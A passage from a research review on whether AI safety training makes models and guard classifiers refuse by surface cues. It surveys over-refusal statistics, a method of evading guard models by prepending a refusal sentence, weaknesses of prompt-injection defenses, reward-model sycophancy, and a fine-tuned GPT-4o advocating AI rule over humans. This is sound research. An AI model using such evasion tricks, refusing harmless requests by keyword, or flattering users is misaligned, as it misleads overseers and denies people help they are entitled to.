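Two other results in the table do not fit a pure keyword rule. The harmful prompts in XSTest contain even more words associated with safe prompts than WildGuard's safe training prompts do, so a pure keyword rule would have let most of them through, but WildGuard caught 91.5% of them. The safe prompts in WildGuardTest use vocabulary almost as alarming as that of the safe prompts in OR-Bench, yet WildGuard's precision on WildGuardTest was 92.6%. Precision also depends on how many safe prompts a benchmark includes, so it allows only a rough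 comparison between benchmarks. WildGuard appears to use both keywords and a fair amount of information about what a prompt asks for.

The evidence on answers is stronger because it has good controls. *When Refusal Looks Safe* inserted a sentence of refusal at the start of 282 harmful answers and left the harmful content unchanged. A guard failed if it classified the original answer as harmful but the altered one as harmless after at least one of three such insertions. As a control, the study also inserted three sentences that contained no refusal, including an irrelevant fact about geography.

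| Guard model | Safe answers in its training data | Failures with a refusal sentence | Failures with a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | about four in five are refusals | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | mostly refusals | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | mostly refusals | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | undisclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% |
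| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | undisclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | undisclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | more varied | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | more varied | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The percentages are shares of all 282 answers, including those a guard had missed from the start. WildGuard had initially caught only 67.4% of the 282, so a refusal sentence could make it miss more than half of the answers it had caught. Smaller guards usually did worse than larger ones from the same family.

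The two guards that barely reacted to refusals were trained on data derived from Aegis2, whose makers had added 5,200 safe answers other than refusals, such as explanations of a danger or offers of different help. This is consistent with the imbalance in the training data causing the shortcut. However, the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods. Retraining one guard on corrected data would be a better test.

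The cue that misled WildGuard was more than a keyword. A bare apology made it miss 7.1% of the harmful answers, while an apology followed by a complete refusal made it miss 37.7%. The closing words of the refusal had no effect by themselves. WildGuard seems to have detected that the answer expressed a refusal, which takes some understanding of language, and then misclassified the answer because of it. The third premise therefore needs a notion of simplicity broad enough to include detecting a refusal, which is harder than detecting the word *sorry* but easier than judging the rest of the answer.

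### What happens when researchers remove the bias

If a guard relies on a cue only because it has learned nothing better, taking the cue away should ruin its judgment. Tasawong and colleagues tried to subtract the influence of keywords from WildGuard's scores. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which mostly destroys the meaning but keeps the keywords, and then computed

adjusted score = score for the prompt − α × λ × score for the shuffled prompt

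where λ depends on the proportion of keywords in the prompt and α sets the strength of the correction. They corrected for one kind of keyword at a time:

| Correction (α = 1) | Average recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 93.6% | 69.2% |
| for harmful-tied words | 86.3% | 75.0% |
| for safe-tied words | 95.0% | 65.1% |

Correcting WildGuard for words associated with harmful prompts made it reject fewer safe prompts but miss more harmful ones. Correcting for words associated with safe prompts had the opposite effect. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that suppressing a shortcut does not make a guard understand intent, and they recommend better training data and methods. Their correction also removes legitimate evidence along with the bias, because it subtracts the score of a shuffled prompt, and a shuffled prompt about poisoning someone still mentions poison. Even a guard that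 understood every prompt would probably lose some accuracy under this correction.

The refusal cue was easier to remove. *When Refusal Looks Safe* searched seven guards for the internal components that carried the shortcut and permanently switched them off, without retraining the rest of the model. These made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components. The average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while the guards' average F1 score on unmodified answers, which combines precision and recall, hardly changed, going from 75.3 to 75.0. The two GuardReasoner models improved less and still failed on 11.7% and 8.5% of the answers.

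These guards had evidently also learned to recognize harmful content, but the refusal cue had been overriding that ability. A model can therefore fail a rewording test badly even when it has learned most of what it needs to pass. The two attempts may differ because alarming words often indicate a harmful topic, while a refusal sentence is very weak evidence of whether the rest of an answer is harmful.

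### Models that write answers

Research on prompt injection bears more directly on assistants than research on guard models does. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material a model will read, such as a web page, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's. One defense is to fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Li and colleagues tested two such defenses, StruQ and SecAlign (which uses preference training), on versions of Llama 3 and Mistral from 2024 or earlier. They used only harmless prompts and looked for three biases.

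One possible surface cue is an instruction's position in the prompt. Planted instructions usually come after the user's own, so a model might learn to ignore whatever comes late. Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and counted a refusal whenever they could not find an answer in the output. By this measure, Mistral trained with SecAlign refused 1.1% of the first questions and 89.6% of the second. With StruQ, the figures were 2.4% and 62.2%.

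Llama 3 with StruQ had a similar gap (6% against 90%), but its result is harder to interpret. Its prompts put the second question in a separate data field, and StruQ deliberately trains models to prioritize the instruction field over the data field, so ignoring that question may be roughly what the developers wanted. Mistral received both questions in the same field, so its result is better evidence.

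The second bias concerned words common in attacks. Li and colleagues tested it with 113 harmless prompts to which other researchers had added three such words. The fine-tuned models and five separate detectors had to classify each prompt as an injection or not. Compared with ordinary harmless prompts, the false alarm rate rose from 13.8% to 53.9% for the detector ProtectAIv2 and from 9.1% to 58.5% for the detector LakeraGuard. It rose by no more than about 22 points for any other detector or fine-tuned model, and did not rise for Mistral with SecAlign.

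However, the two sets of prompts could differ in other ways. In a cleaner test, Li and colleagues removed the three words from the same 113 prompts. ProtectAIv2's rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, so it had relied heavily on those words. LakeraGuard's fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%, so something else about the prompts caused most of its false alarms. They also planned a control in which they inserted neutral technical words of similar length. They state that these words did not raise the refusal rate, but they give no figures.

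Their evidence for the third bias, against unfamiliar topics, is weak. Fine-tuning did lower the models' accuracy on exam questions, in one case from an average of 31.6% to 12.8%. But nobody compared familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, so the drop could reflect general damage to the models.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes the same kind of failure in defenses for agents, which missed 73–86% of attacks that lacked the usual cues and rejected 25–71% of harmless material. It also describes the standard benchmarks as consisting of synthetic attacks with explicit markers, which matches the fourth premise.

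The best demonstration in a model that writes ordinary answers is *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025). Chen and colleagues studied LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Other researchers had made it safer by fine-tuning it on VLGuard, a dataset that pairs unsafe requests with refusals and safe requests with answers. Chen and colleagues counted the first words of those requests and found that a single question word began more than 80% of the safe ones, while "Share" began only unsafe ones.

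They then rewrote each harmless test request to begin with "Share". For each harmful request, they wrote three paraphrases that began with the common question word and counted a success if any of the three obtained a harmful answer. The results for the seven-billion-parameter version were as follows.

| Model | Harmless requests refused: original / reworded | Attack success rate: original / reworded |
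|---|---|---|
| Before safety fine-tuning | 0.4% / 0.4% | 64.3% / 90.3% |
| After safety fine-tuning | 4.5% / 91.8% | 0.2% / 55.0% |

The first column of results is strong evidence that fine-tuning taught the cue. Opening with "Share" had no effect on the model before fine-tuning, but afterwards it made the model refuse nearly everything. The 13-billion-parameter version behaved almost the same way (4.8% before and 92.6% after).

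The attack success rates need a little care to interpret, since three attempts give a model three chances to fail, and the rate also rose in the model without safety fine-tuning. But in the fine-tuned model, a single paraphrase raised the rate from 0.2% to 24.7%, and paraphrases without the question word remained ineffective. A well-known attack that searches for a string of characters to append to a request raised the rate to only 5.5%. The researchers had optimized the string on the original model with a single request, so a better search might have raised the rate further, but the fine-tuned model was clearly far more sensitive to the cue from its own training data.

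Chen and colleagues also trained the model by "unlearning", which weakens its ability to produce unsafe content without showing it any refusals to imitate. Depending on the method, 10–13% of harmful requests then succeeded after rewording, and the model refused 8–12% of harmless requests that began with "Share". Most of the model's sensitivity to first words had therefore come from training that paired those words with refusals.

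### From narrow training to general assistants

LLaVA-1.5 satisfied all four premises about as well as any model could. It had little safety training before VLGuard, VLGuard had an obvious cue, and its test requests shared that cue. Developers of general assistants use much more varied data and several kinds of training. Their requests may contain no single word that predicts refusal nearly as well, and a cue that works in one part of the data may fail in another. The evidence from LLaVA-1.5 shows that safety training can teach a generative model to refuse by surface cues, but not how often this happens when the training is broad.

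*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* offers some evidence from text-only chat models, though it too concerns fine-tuning. The researchers had GPT-4o take harmful training requests and delete the words that stated the harm, and they called what remained "refusal triggers". Among harmless requests, those the models refused produced activations closer to those of the triggers than those the models answered did. One would expect this if the leftover wording caused the refusals, but requests can also have similar activations because they share a topic, which is a less superficial reason for caution than phrasing.

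Even with narrow training, the premises do not determine what a model will learn. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Gemma-2-9B in two ways on the same mixture of prompts. The model trained to imitate plain answers and refusals refused 36.0% of 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, while the model trained on outputs that first reasoned about whether the request was safe refused 0.8%. The attack success rate on the StrongREJECT benchmark was also lower for the model trained on reasoning, at 7.9% compared with 31.0%. The wording of the prompts predicted the labels equally well in both cases, so the second premise was equally true of both models. Training on reasoning also reduced false refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but they remained common, at 42.8% and 24.0%.

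Outsiders cannot repeat the word counts for most leading assistants, because the companies do not publish their safety data. They can still run rewording tests.

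## The reply that larger models rely less on shortcuts

The argument that models rely on surface cues assumes that when two features both predict the right output, a model learns the simpler one first. Which feature is simpler depends on the model. An untrained network can learn to detect a single word much sooner than it can learn grammar, but a pretrained one has already learned a good deal of grammar. People who expect shortcuts to fade as models grow argue that more pretraining makes the intended feature easier to use, so a fine-tuned model need not rely on the cue. On this view, BERT did badly on HANS, McCoy and colleagues' test for reliance on word overlap, because the model was small and its pretraining was short. They therefore expect larger models to rely less on word overlap, and also less on alarming words in a request.

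### How much text it takes to prefer grammar

A model may be able to detect a feature without tending to rely on it. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured detection and reliance separately. They pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and also tested the published RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

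They then fine-tuned every model on 20 classification tasks whose training data fitted two rules equally well. In one task, the sentences labeled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while the sentences labeled 0 had neither. Each test sentence had only one of the two features, so a model's answers showed which rule it had learned.

In control tasks with only one rule to learn, even the models with little pretraining could detect nearly all the features. But when a surface cue was also available, the models pretrained on 1 billion words or fewer mostly used the cue. Only RoBERTa-base consistently leaned toward grammar, and it still used the cue much of the time. For example, it usually ignored whether "the" was present, but the models in general strongly preferred to use capitalization.

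Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a small share of the training sentences with exceptions that followed the grammatical rule but broke the surface one. The models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the grammatical rule when the exceptions rose from 0.1% to 0.3% of the data. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%, and the ones pretrained on 1 million never fully switched. In one task, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 exceptions among 10,000 examples to switch.

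This is good evidence for the reply, and it is consistent with BERT's behavior on HANS, where BERT could tell subjects from objects but did not use that ability. The evidence doesn't isolate the effect of size, since some of the models pretrained on less text were also smaller.

### Learning from the exceptions

MultiNLI, the dataset from which BERT learned the overlap rule, contains a few exceptions to it, pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports 727 of them among the 393,000 training pairs. McCoy and colleagues had counted 261.

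To test whether these exceptions mattered, Tu and colleagues removed pairs in which the second sentence did not follow from the first, starting with those that had the most overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. At a cut of 6.4%, most of the pretrained models were close to chance, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a similar drop. The pretrained models therefore needed more than general knowledge of language to learn that the overlap rule was wrong. They learned it from a handful of exceptions, which models without pretraining could not use.

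The exceptions also took longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI items leveled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth pass. A developer who stopped training when MultiNLI accuracy leveled off would have ended up with a model that relied more on the shortcut.

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, repeated the HANS test on a wider range of model sizes. The table shows their results next to those of Tu and colleagues, who also tested whether models can tell if two questions mean the same thing. The test for that task, PAWS, pairs questions such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" with a copy in which "smart" and "dumb" are swapped. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT, but its developers pretrained it on about ten times as much text.

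| Model | Parameters | HANS (2021 runs) | HANS (2020 runs) | PAWS (2020 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4 million | 50.0% | – | – |
| BERT-medium | 42 million | 52.0% | – | – |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 69.0% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 77.8% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 77.7% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 82.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

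Scores on HANS do rise with size, but only past a threshold. BERT-medium has almost ten times as many parameters as BERT-tiny but scored only two points higher. More pretraining text could also make up for smaller size, since RoBERTa-base matched BERT-large with about a third of the parameters. ALBERT, which shares parameters between its layers, scored about 70% with only 11 to 17 million parameters. Details of the training program also mattered, since BERT-base scored 69% with Bhargava and colleagues' own program and 54% with a standard one.

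A model could score better on HANS and still rely on word overlap. Bhargava and colleagues took training pairs that were hard for BERT-base and RoBERTa-base and randomly garbled some of the words. Accuracy rose on pairs labeled *entailment* and fell on contradictions. They suggest that the models relied on the remaining overlap when they could not detect anything subtler.

On PAWS, neither size nor extra text made much difference, and a BERT with no pretraining scored 40.6%. Tu and colleagues found only 247 relevant exceptions in the training data for this task. The PAWS sentences are also more complicated, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 in HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on equal numbers of examples from the two tests, all of them soon reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching about 90% on PAWS. Pretraining evidently lets a model learn from fewer exceptions,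 but the number it needs still depends on how hard the intended distinction is to learn.

Supporters of the reply can also point to broader tests of robustness. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained models on text from one source and tested them on text from another, using seven datasets. On a sentence-similarity task, an older kind of network scored more than 35% lower on the new source than on the original, while RoBERTa scored slightly higher. Within the BERT and ALBERT families, however, larger models lost as much performance as smaller ones. RoBERTa was more robust than BERT-large, probably in part because it was pretrained on a larger and more varied collection of text.

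But text from a new source can contain the same cue. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, ranked question-answering models by their scores on five outside datasets and by how heavily they relied on five known shortcuts. For two of the datasets, the two rankings were only weakly correlated (0.25 and 0.09), and ranking the models by their scores on the ordinary held-out test matched the shortcut ranking more closely (0.70). Models trained on the outside datasets often learned the same shortcuts as the original models. The results of Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore weak evidence about shortcuts, whatever they show about robustness in general.

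### Two features that always agree

More recent experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, covered many more features. Researchers fine-tuned the model to sort passages into two categories that differed in two of 37 features. In the first experiments, the two features always occurred together in the training passages. The researchers then tested the model on passages that had only one of the two features. After training on Spanish computer code and English prose, for example, the model sorted new passages by language and ignored whether they were code.

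The researchers found that they could give each feature a single number, its strength, such that

preference for feature A over feature B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

The preference is the model's average log-odds of following A rather than B when the two conflict. Strengths estimated from the other pairs predicted the winner of a new pair 92.4% of the time.

The language of a passage and the use of digits in place of letters, which both run through the whole text, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistake) were among the weakest. When the emotional training passages contained lies and the flat ones were truthful, the model learned to sort by tone, and it confidently grouped a flat passage full of lies with the truthful ones. In smaller follow-up experiments, the researchers trained the model to behave differently toward the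 two groups, for instance by refusing. Its behavior mostly followed the same feature it had relied on in the sorting task.

Scale helped somewhat. In Qwen3.6-27B, which is about sixteen times as large, all the safety-related features became stronger, especially harmfulness. Stating the intended feature in the prompt also helped, and at this size it worked even for lying. Adding exceptions helped too, and the effect depended on their number rather than their share of the data.

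These results need some caution because another model wrote the passages, and "harmfulness" meant that a passage gave harmful advice, not that a user had a harmful purpose. AI agents carried out most of the experiments, and the researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong, though they were fairly confident of the overall picture.

### Cues planted in the prompt

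A large language model can learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Some experiments have found that larger models rely more on shortcuts than smaller ones when they learn this way.

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models four labeled examples of a task such as judging whether a film review is positive. They added an irrelevant word or sentence to the end of every example with one label, then to test items whose correct label was the other one. When they added a sentence, accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 90.1% to 68.3% for OPT-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 96.0% to 62.3% for OPT-13B.

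Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use such cues, but their full results are less regular. Averaged over four datasets, the planted word lowered the four OPT models' scores by 8.8, 5.4, 9.4 and 18.9 points, from the smallest model to the largest, and the planted sentence lowered them by 29.6, 30.9, 29.5 and 32.9 points. Only the largest model's drop stands out, mainly with the planted word.

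*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested newer models on six kinds of shortcut, including the three rules from HANS. The table gives average accuracy across those three rules on items where the rules are wrong, so a low score means heavy reliance on overlap.

| Prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 37.3% | 16.3% | 43.1% | 84.5% |
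| With worked examples | 56.0% | 24.3% | 2.8% | 87.5% |
| Instructions, with step-by-step reasoning | 40.7% | 57.7% | 46.6% | 85.1% |
| Worked examples, with step-by-step reasoning | 38.2% | 40.3% | 52.9% | 84.7% |

Yuan and colleagues report that larger models rely on shortcuts more than smaller ones do when answering without reasoning. On these items, that is true of the Llama models only when the prompt includes worked examples. In that condition, the 70-billion-parameter model labeled nearly every pair *entailment*. The smallest model looks much better, but it was right on only 58.6% of the items where the overlap rule works. It was close to guessing, so its better result does not mean it had overcome the shortcut.

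The worked examples may have made the results worse because they came from MultiNLI, where exceptions to the overlap rule are so rare that three random examples would almost never include one. Step-by-step reasoning reversed most of the decline, and with it the largest Llama model did best of the three models.

GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published, did far better than any of them with every kind of prompt. But its accuracy with an instructions-only prompt fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when Yuan and colleagues added an irrelevant truism containing a negative word (such as "and green is not red") to each hypothesis.

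### Newer models and longer reasoning

Developers have long since replaced all the models that Tang, Yuan and their colleagues tested. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and size appears to help these models only modestly. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models with up to 30 billion parameters. Misleading cues swayed about 27% of answers in smaller models and 20% in larger ones, though one type of cue swayed larger models more.

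Even if step-by-step reasoning weakens shortcuts, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found cases where longer reasoning strengthens them. In one task, they told models that someone had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematics, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed less with reasoning length.

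Gema and colleagues also had models predict students' grades from several features. With longer reasoning, some models moved from sensible assumptions to plausible but misleading features. A few worked examples largely corrected this. The examples in Yuan and colleagues' prompts had the opposite effect, perhaps because they contained almost no evidence against the shortcut, whereas the grade examples showed which features were associated with higher grades.

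Reasoning models can have shortcuts of their own. According to *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025), they are more easily swayed than standard models by phrases that merely sound like reasoning, such as "wait, let me think".

Two other recent experiments planted cues in the training data, which is closer to what happens in safety training. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which an irrelevant pattern accompanied either 10% or 90% of the correct answers. The higher share often lowered accuracy, but in some settings accuracy stayed the same or rose. Larger models may have been more robust overall, but Shuieh and colleagues call this result inconclusive.

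*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent that could search the web or run code. When the researchers planted a cue in the factual questions, where searching is useful, the agent learned to search whenever it saw the cue, even on math problems, where searching was pointless. A matching cue for running code, planted in the math problems, had almost no effect. During training, the agent had steadily improved at the factual questions but hardly at all at math. Perhaps a model learns to rely on a cue mainly where training is changing its behavior. If so, models would be likely to learn such cues during safety training, because it is meant to change when they refuse.

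### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the models had different amounts of evidence against the cue. MultiNLI contains hundreds of exceptions to the overlap rule, and models with better pretraining learned more from them. In Tang and colleagues' prompts, the planted word always went with the same label, so the examples gave no evidence that it was not part of the task. A model that learns well from very few examples benefits when they expose a shortcut, but it will also pick up a shortcut that they contain, which hurts it. Planting the cue in just one of eight examples did more harm than planting it in four.

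Fine-tuning can also go through the same exceptions ten times and gradually change the model's weights, while a prompt presents a few examples once. Safety training changes the weights too, so the fine-tuning experiments are the closer comparison, and their results are more favorable to the reply.

"Larger" can also mean more parameters, more pretraining text, more varied text or more room to reason, and these may not have the same effect. Models related to BERT gained at least as much from text as from parameters. Reasoning helps when a model could work out the right answer but would not reach it immediately, but it also gives irrelevant details more chances to affect the answer. The evidence best supports a narrower claim than the original reply, that a model with more pretraining needs fewer exceptions to a cue before it stops relying on it.

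### What safety data would need to contain

The reply applies to safety only if the training data includes requests whose wording is misleading about their intent. These would include harmless requests in alarming words, paired with proper answers, and harmful requests in mild language, paired with refusals.

Without such examples, increasing a model's size may do very little to reduce its reliance on shortcuts. After training on data in which only unsafe requests began with "Share", the larger version of the image-reading model LLaVA-1.5 refused harmless requests that began with the word as readily as the smaller one. But the two versions are fairly close in size, and both are old.

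It is hard to estimate how many exceptions a current assistant would need. For RoBERTa-base, 10 exceptions in 10,000 examples could be enough, but it only had to prefer one simple grammatical feature to one surface cue. Judging what someone intends to do with an answer is much harder, and Warstadt and colleagues expect higher-level features to require more data. However, pretraining for current models uses far more than 30 billion words, which should make each exception more effective.

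The exceptions would also have to cover many different cues. Training BERT on HANS-like examples removed its reliance on overlap but apparently gave it a new shortcut for passive sentences. And developers would have to measure performance on the exceptions separately, because a model's overall refusal score could level off well before the model learned from them, as BERT's MultiNLI score did.

*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that breaking misleading correlations during the safety training of reasoning models made them more robust to attack and reduced false refusals, while preserving their ability to reason. The models included versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, so even fairly capable models benefited.

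## The reply that preference training differs from training a classifier

The other main reply is that safety training differs too much from classifier training for BERT's failures to predict much about it. BERT was trained to pick one of three labels for sentence pairs that people had written and labeled. A language model has learned far more before safety training begins, and it is then trained on scores for whole answers, usually ones it generated itself. Training also penalizes it for moving far from its starting point. The scores come from a reward model instead of an answer key, and some developers also train the model on the reasons for their rules. These differences are real, but some of them make shortcuts more likely.

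### Concepts the model already has

Pretraining data includes accounts of poisonings from novels, court reports and toxicology textbooks, so a language model can probably represent whether a request is dangerous before safety training begins. Safety training would then only have to connect that concept to refusal. Arditi and colleagues found some support for this in the pretrained versions of the chat models they studied, where the refusal direction already separated harmful instructions from harmless ones. Safety training seems to have used an existing representation, though it could still partly reflect vocabulary.

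Pretraining supports the reply, especially for larger models, but a model can have a concept without relying on it, as BERT's use of word overlap and the experiments on Qwen3-1.7B showed. The training data therefore still need examples where the cue fails.

### Scores for whole answers

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same request, and this rules out one kind of shortcut. Any score can be split into three parts:

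score = A(request) + B(answer) + C(request, answer)

A reward model's score can be split into a part that depends only on the request, a part that depends only on the answer, and a part that depends on how the two fit together. The loss uses the difference between two scores for the same request, so the first part cancels out. A reward model therefore can't lower its loss by learning that a request looks alarming, whereas a natural language inference classifier could lower its loss a great deal by learning to associate "nobody" with contradiction.

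But the rule "refusals are better when the request contains alarming words" depends on both the request and the answer, so it belongs to C. It would correctly predict most comparisons in a typical set of safety data. Comparing whole answers penalizes this rule only if the data include harmless requests that contain alarming words, for which the refusal should be ranked lower.

A model trained on answers it writes itself can still learn a shortcut. A common form of reinforcement learning compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same request. Suppose that three of four answers to a harmful request are refusals, which score 1, and the fourth is harmful and scores 0. The average is 0.75, so training makes the refusals somewhat more likely and the harmful answer much less likely. Once all four are refusals, every answer gets the average score and the request stops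 contributing to training. This happens whether the model is responding to the user's purpose or to a single word in the request. Real reward models give slightly different scores to different refusals, so training continues, but it mostly improves how the refusals are phrased.

Shuieh and colleagues planted irrelevant patterns in 10% or 90% of the training data and compared supervised training with two preference methods, direct preference optimization (DPO) and Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO). KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad. They trained 162 models in all.

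Neither supervised nor preference training did better overall. On math problems, DPO and KTO scored higher than supervised training at both levels of contamination. On most of the document question-answering datasets, supervised training scored higher, roughly 40–48% against 30–34%. Shuieh and colleagues suspect that imitating a complete answer makes a model attend to the document, while preference methods may overemphasize any pattern that separates good answers from bad ones. On instruction-following, most of the models did badly regardless of method.

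None of these tasks concerned safety, but one dataset closely resembles refusal training. Its planted pattern was that the preferred response to a question was always "no answer". Accuracy dropped sharply when the share of such examples rose from 10% to 90%, much as we would expect if the model had learned to decline too readily. The study does not test the strongest form of the reply, because DPO and KTO learned from responses prepared in advance, but it does show that a preference objective does not always protect against planted cues.

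### The penalty for drift

Some supporters of the reply expect the drift penalty to favor small changes, such as connecting refusal to an existing concept of harm. But connecting refusal to a few alarming words might be an equally small change. The penalty does not directly favor either one, because two internal rules that produce the same outputs receive the same penalty.

The penalty differs between the rules only on requests where they disagree. A keyword rule adds drift by refusing harmless requests that the starting model would have answered. It adds no drift on mildly worded harmful requests, because it doesn't change how the model responds to them. So the penalty slightly discourages false refusals and slightly encourages failures to refuse harmful requests.

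Both effects are probably tiny. If the starting model refuses a certain request 1% of the time, making it always refuse adds at least ln(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6 units of drift. With the weight of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, that drift lowers the reward by 0.0046 points, while a preferred answer can easily score a point or two higher than the alternative. The large changes that Qi and colleagues measured in the first few words of answers do suggest that training tends to find solutions near its starting point. But which rule is nearer depends on how the pretrained model represents harm, and we can learn little about that from the penalty.

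### The reward model's own shortcuts

The reply is weakest where it concerns the reward model, because a reward model is a text classifier trained on people's choices between answers. Those people had habits, as SNLI's crowd workers did, and a reward model can learn their habits instead of their judgments.

Length is the best-known example. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) found that much of the improvement in reward during preference training came from longer answers. Training with a score based only on length, in place of the reward model, still reproduced most of the gains that people usually credit to learned preferences. Reward models can also favor answers that agree with the user, which encourages sycophancy.

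Reinforcement learning makes such biases worse than they would be in an ordinary classifier. A classifier with a shortcut makes mistakes only on the inputs that expose it. A language model in training keeps producing new answers and learns to favor those that score highest, so it tends to find answers the reward model overrates. If longer answers score higher regardless of quality, the language model will write longer answers.

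The same could happen with refusals. Suppose a reward model scores a refusal highly whenever a request mentions a weapon. Even a language model that fully understood the request would get a higher reward for refusing, so training would gradually lead it to refuse harmless requests that mention weapons. Its knowledge from pretraining would not prevent this, because the error is in what training rewards.

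### Training that supplies reasons

Newer methods give the model more to learn from than a preference between two answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used to train its o1 and o3 models. The developers give a reasoning model a request and the written safety policy for that kind of request, and tell it to consult the policy before answering. They record its reasoning and answer, and use a second model to filter out unsafe answers. Then they train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone, and follow this with reinforcement learning.

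A model trained this way has learned to reason through the policy, which is very different from what BERT was taught. Gemma-2-9B's false refusals dropped sharply after Nguyen and colleagues trained it on reasoning, which suggests that this difference can matter a lot. But the reasoning can also depend on how a request is worded. In an example from the OpenAI researchers, o3 received two requests for the same technical details about pyrotechnics. One was worded like an engineering problem, and o3 treated it as a calculation in its reasoning and answered in full. The other asked more plainly how to do it, and o3 reasoned that the policy prohibited an answer. This is a single pair of requests, chosen to make a point, but it shows that a model can apply a policy to its first impression of a request.

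OpenAI's response was to stop making refusal the main thing that training rewards. Its safe-completion method, which it used for GPT-5 in August 2025, scores each answer for safety and for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies them:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A detailed harmful answer gets a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal is perfectly safe but might score only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the general principles, leaves out the dangerous details and suggests a lawful alternative might get 0.7. Bai and colleagues suspected that their own training gave the model an incentive to detect harmful requests crudely and refuse them flatly. Multiplying the scores removes most of that incentive. A cue could still trigger a stock reply of warnings and alternatives, but that reply would score lower than a real answer whenever the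 request was harmless.

OpenAI compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see the company's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. In automatic grading, the safety gain appeared mainly on requests that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose, as one would expect if the model had come to rely less on how a request sounds.

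The finished products differed more, but they also differed in many ways besides safety training. On requests about dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. These experiments show that the newer models make fewer and milder mistakes. But none of the experiments reworded requests while keeping their purpose fixed, so the remaining mistakes could still depend on wording. The policy also still tells the model to refuse when a user states an intention to do harm, so the model must still judge the request.

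Anthropic has also moved toward explaining the behavior it wants. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which it uses in training, mostly gives reasons for that behavior and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. Anthropic chose this approach partly because it worries about how rules generalize. A model that learns always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't serve the person, might come to treat protecting itself as more important than helping. Bai and colleagues' early models recommended therapy too readily, which a keyword account would explain as just a bad trigger, but Anthropic worries that such training could also give a model a bad character.

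### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that this worry is reasonable. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws into its code without telling the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were plainly misaligned, such as recommending that AI rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

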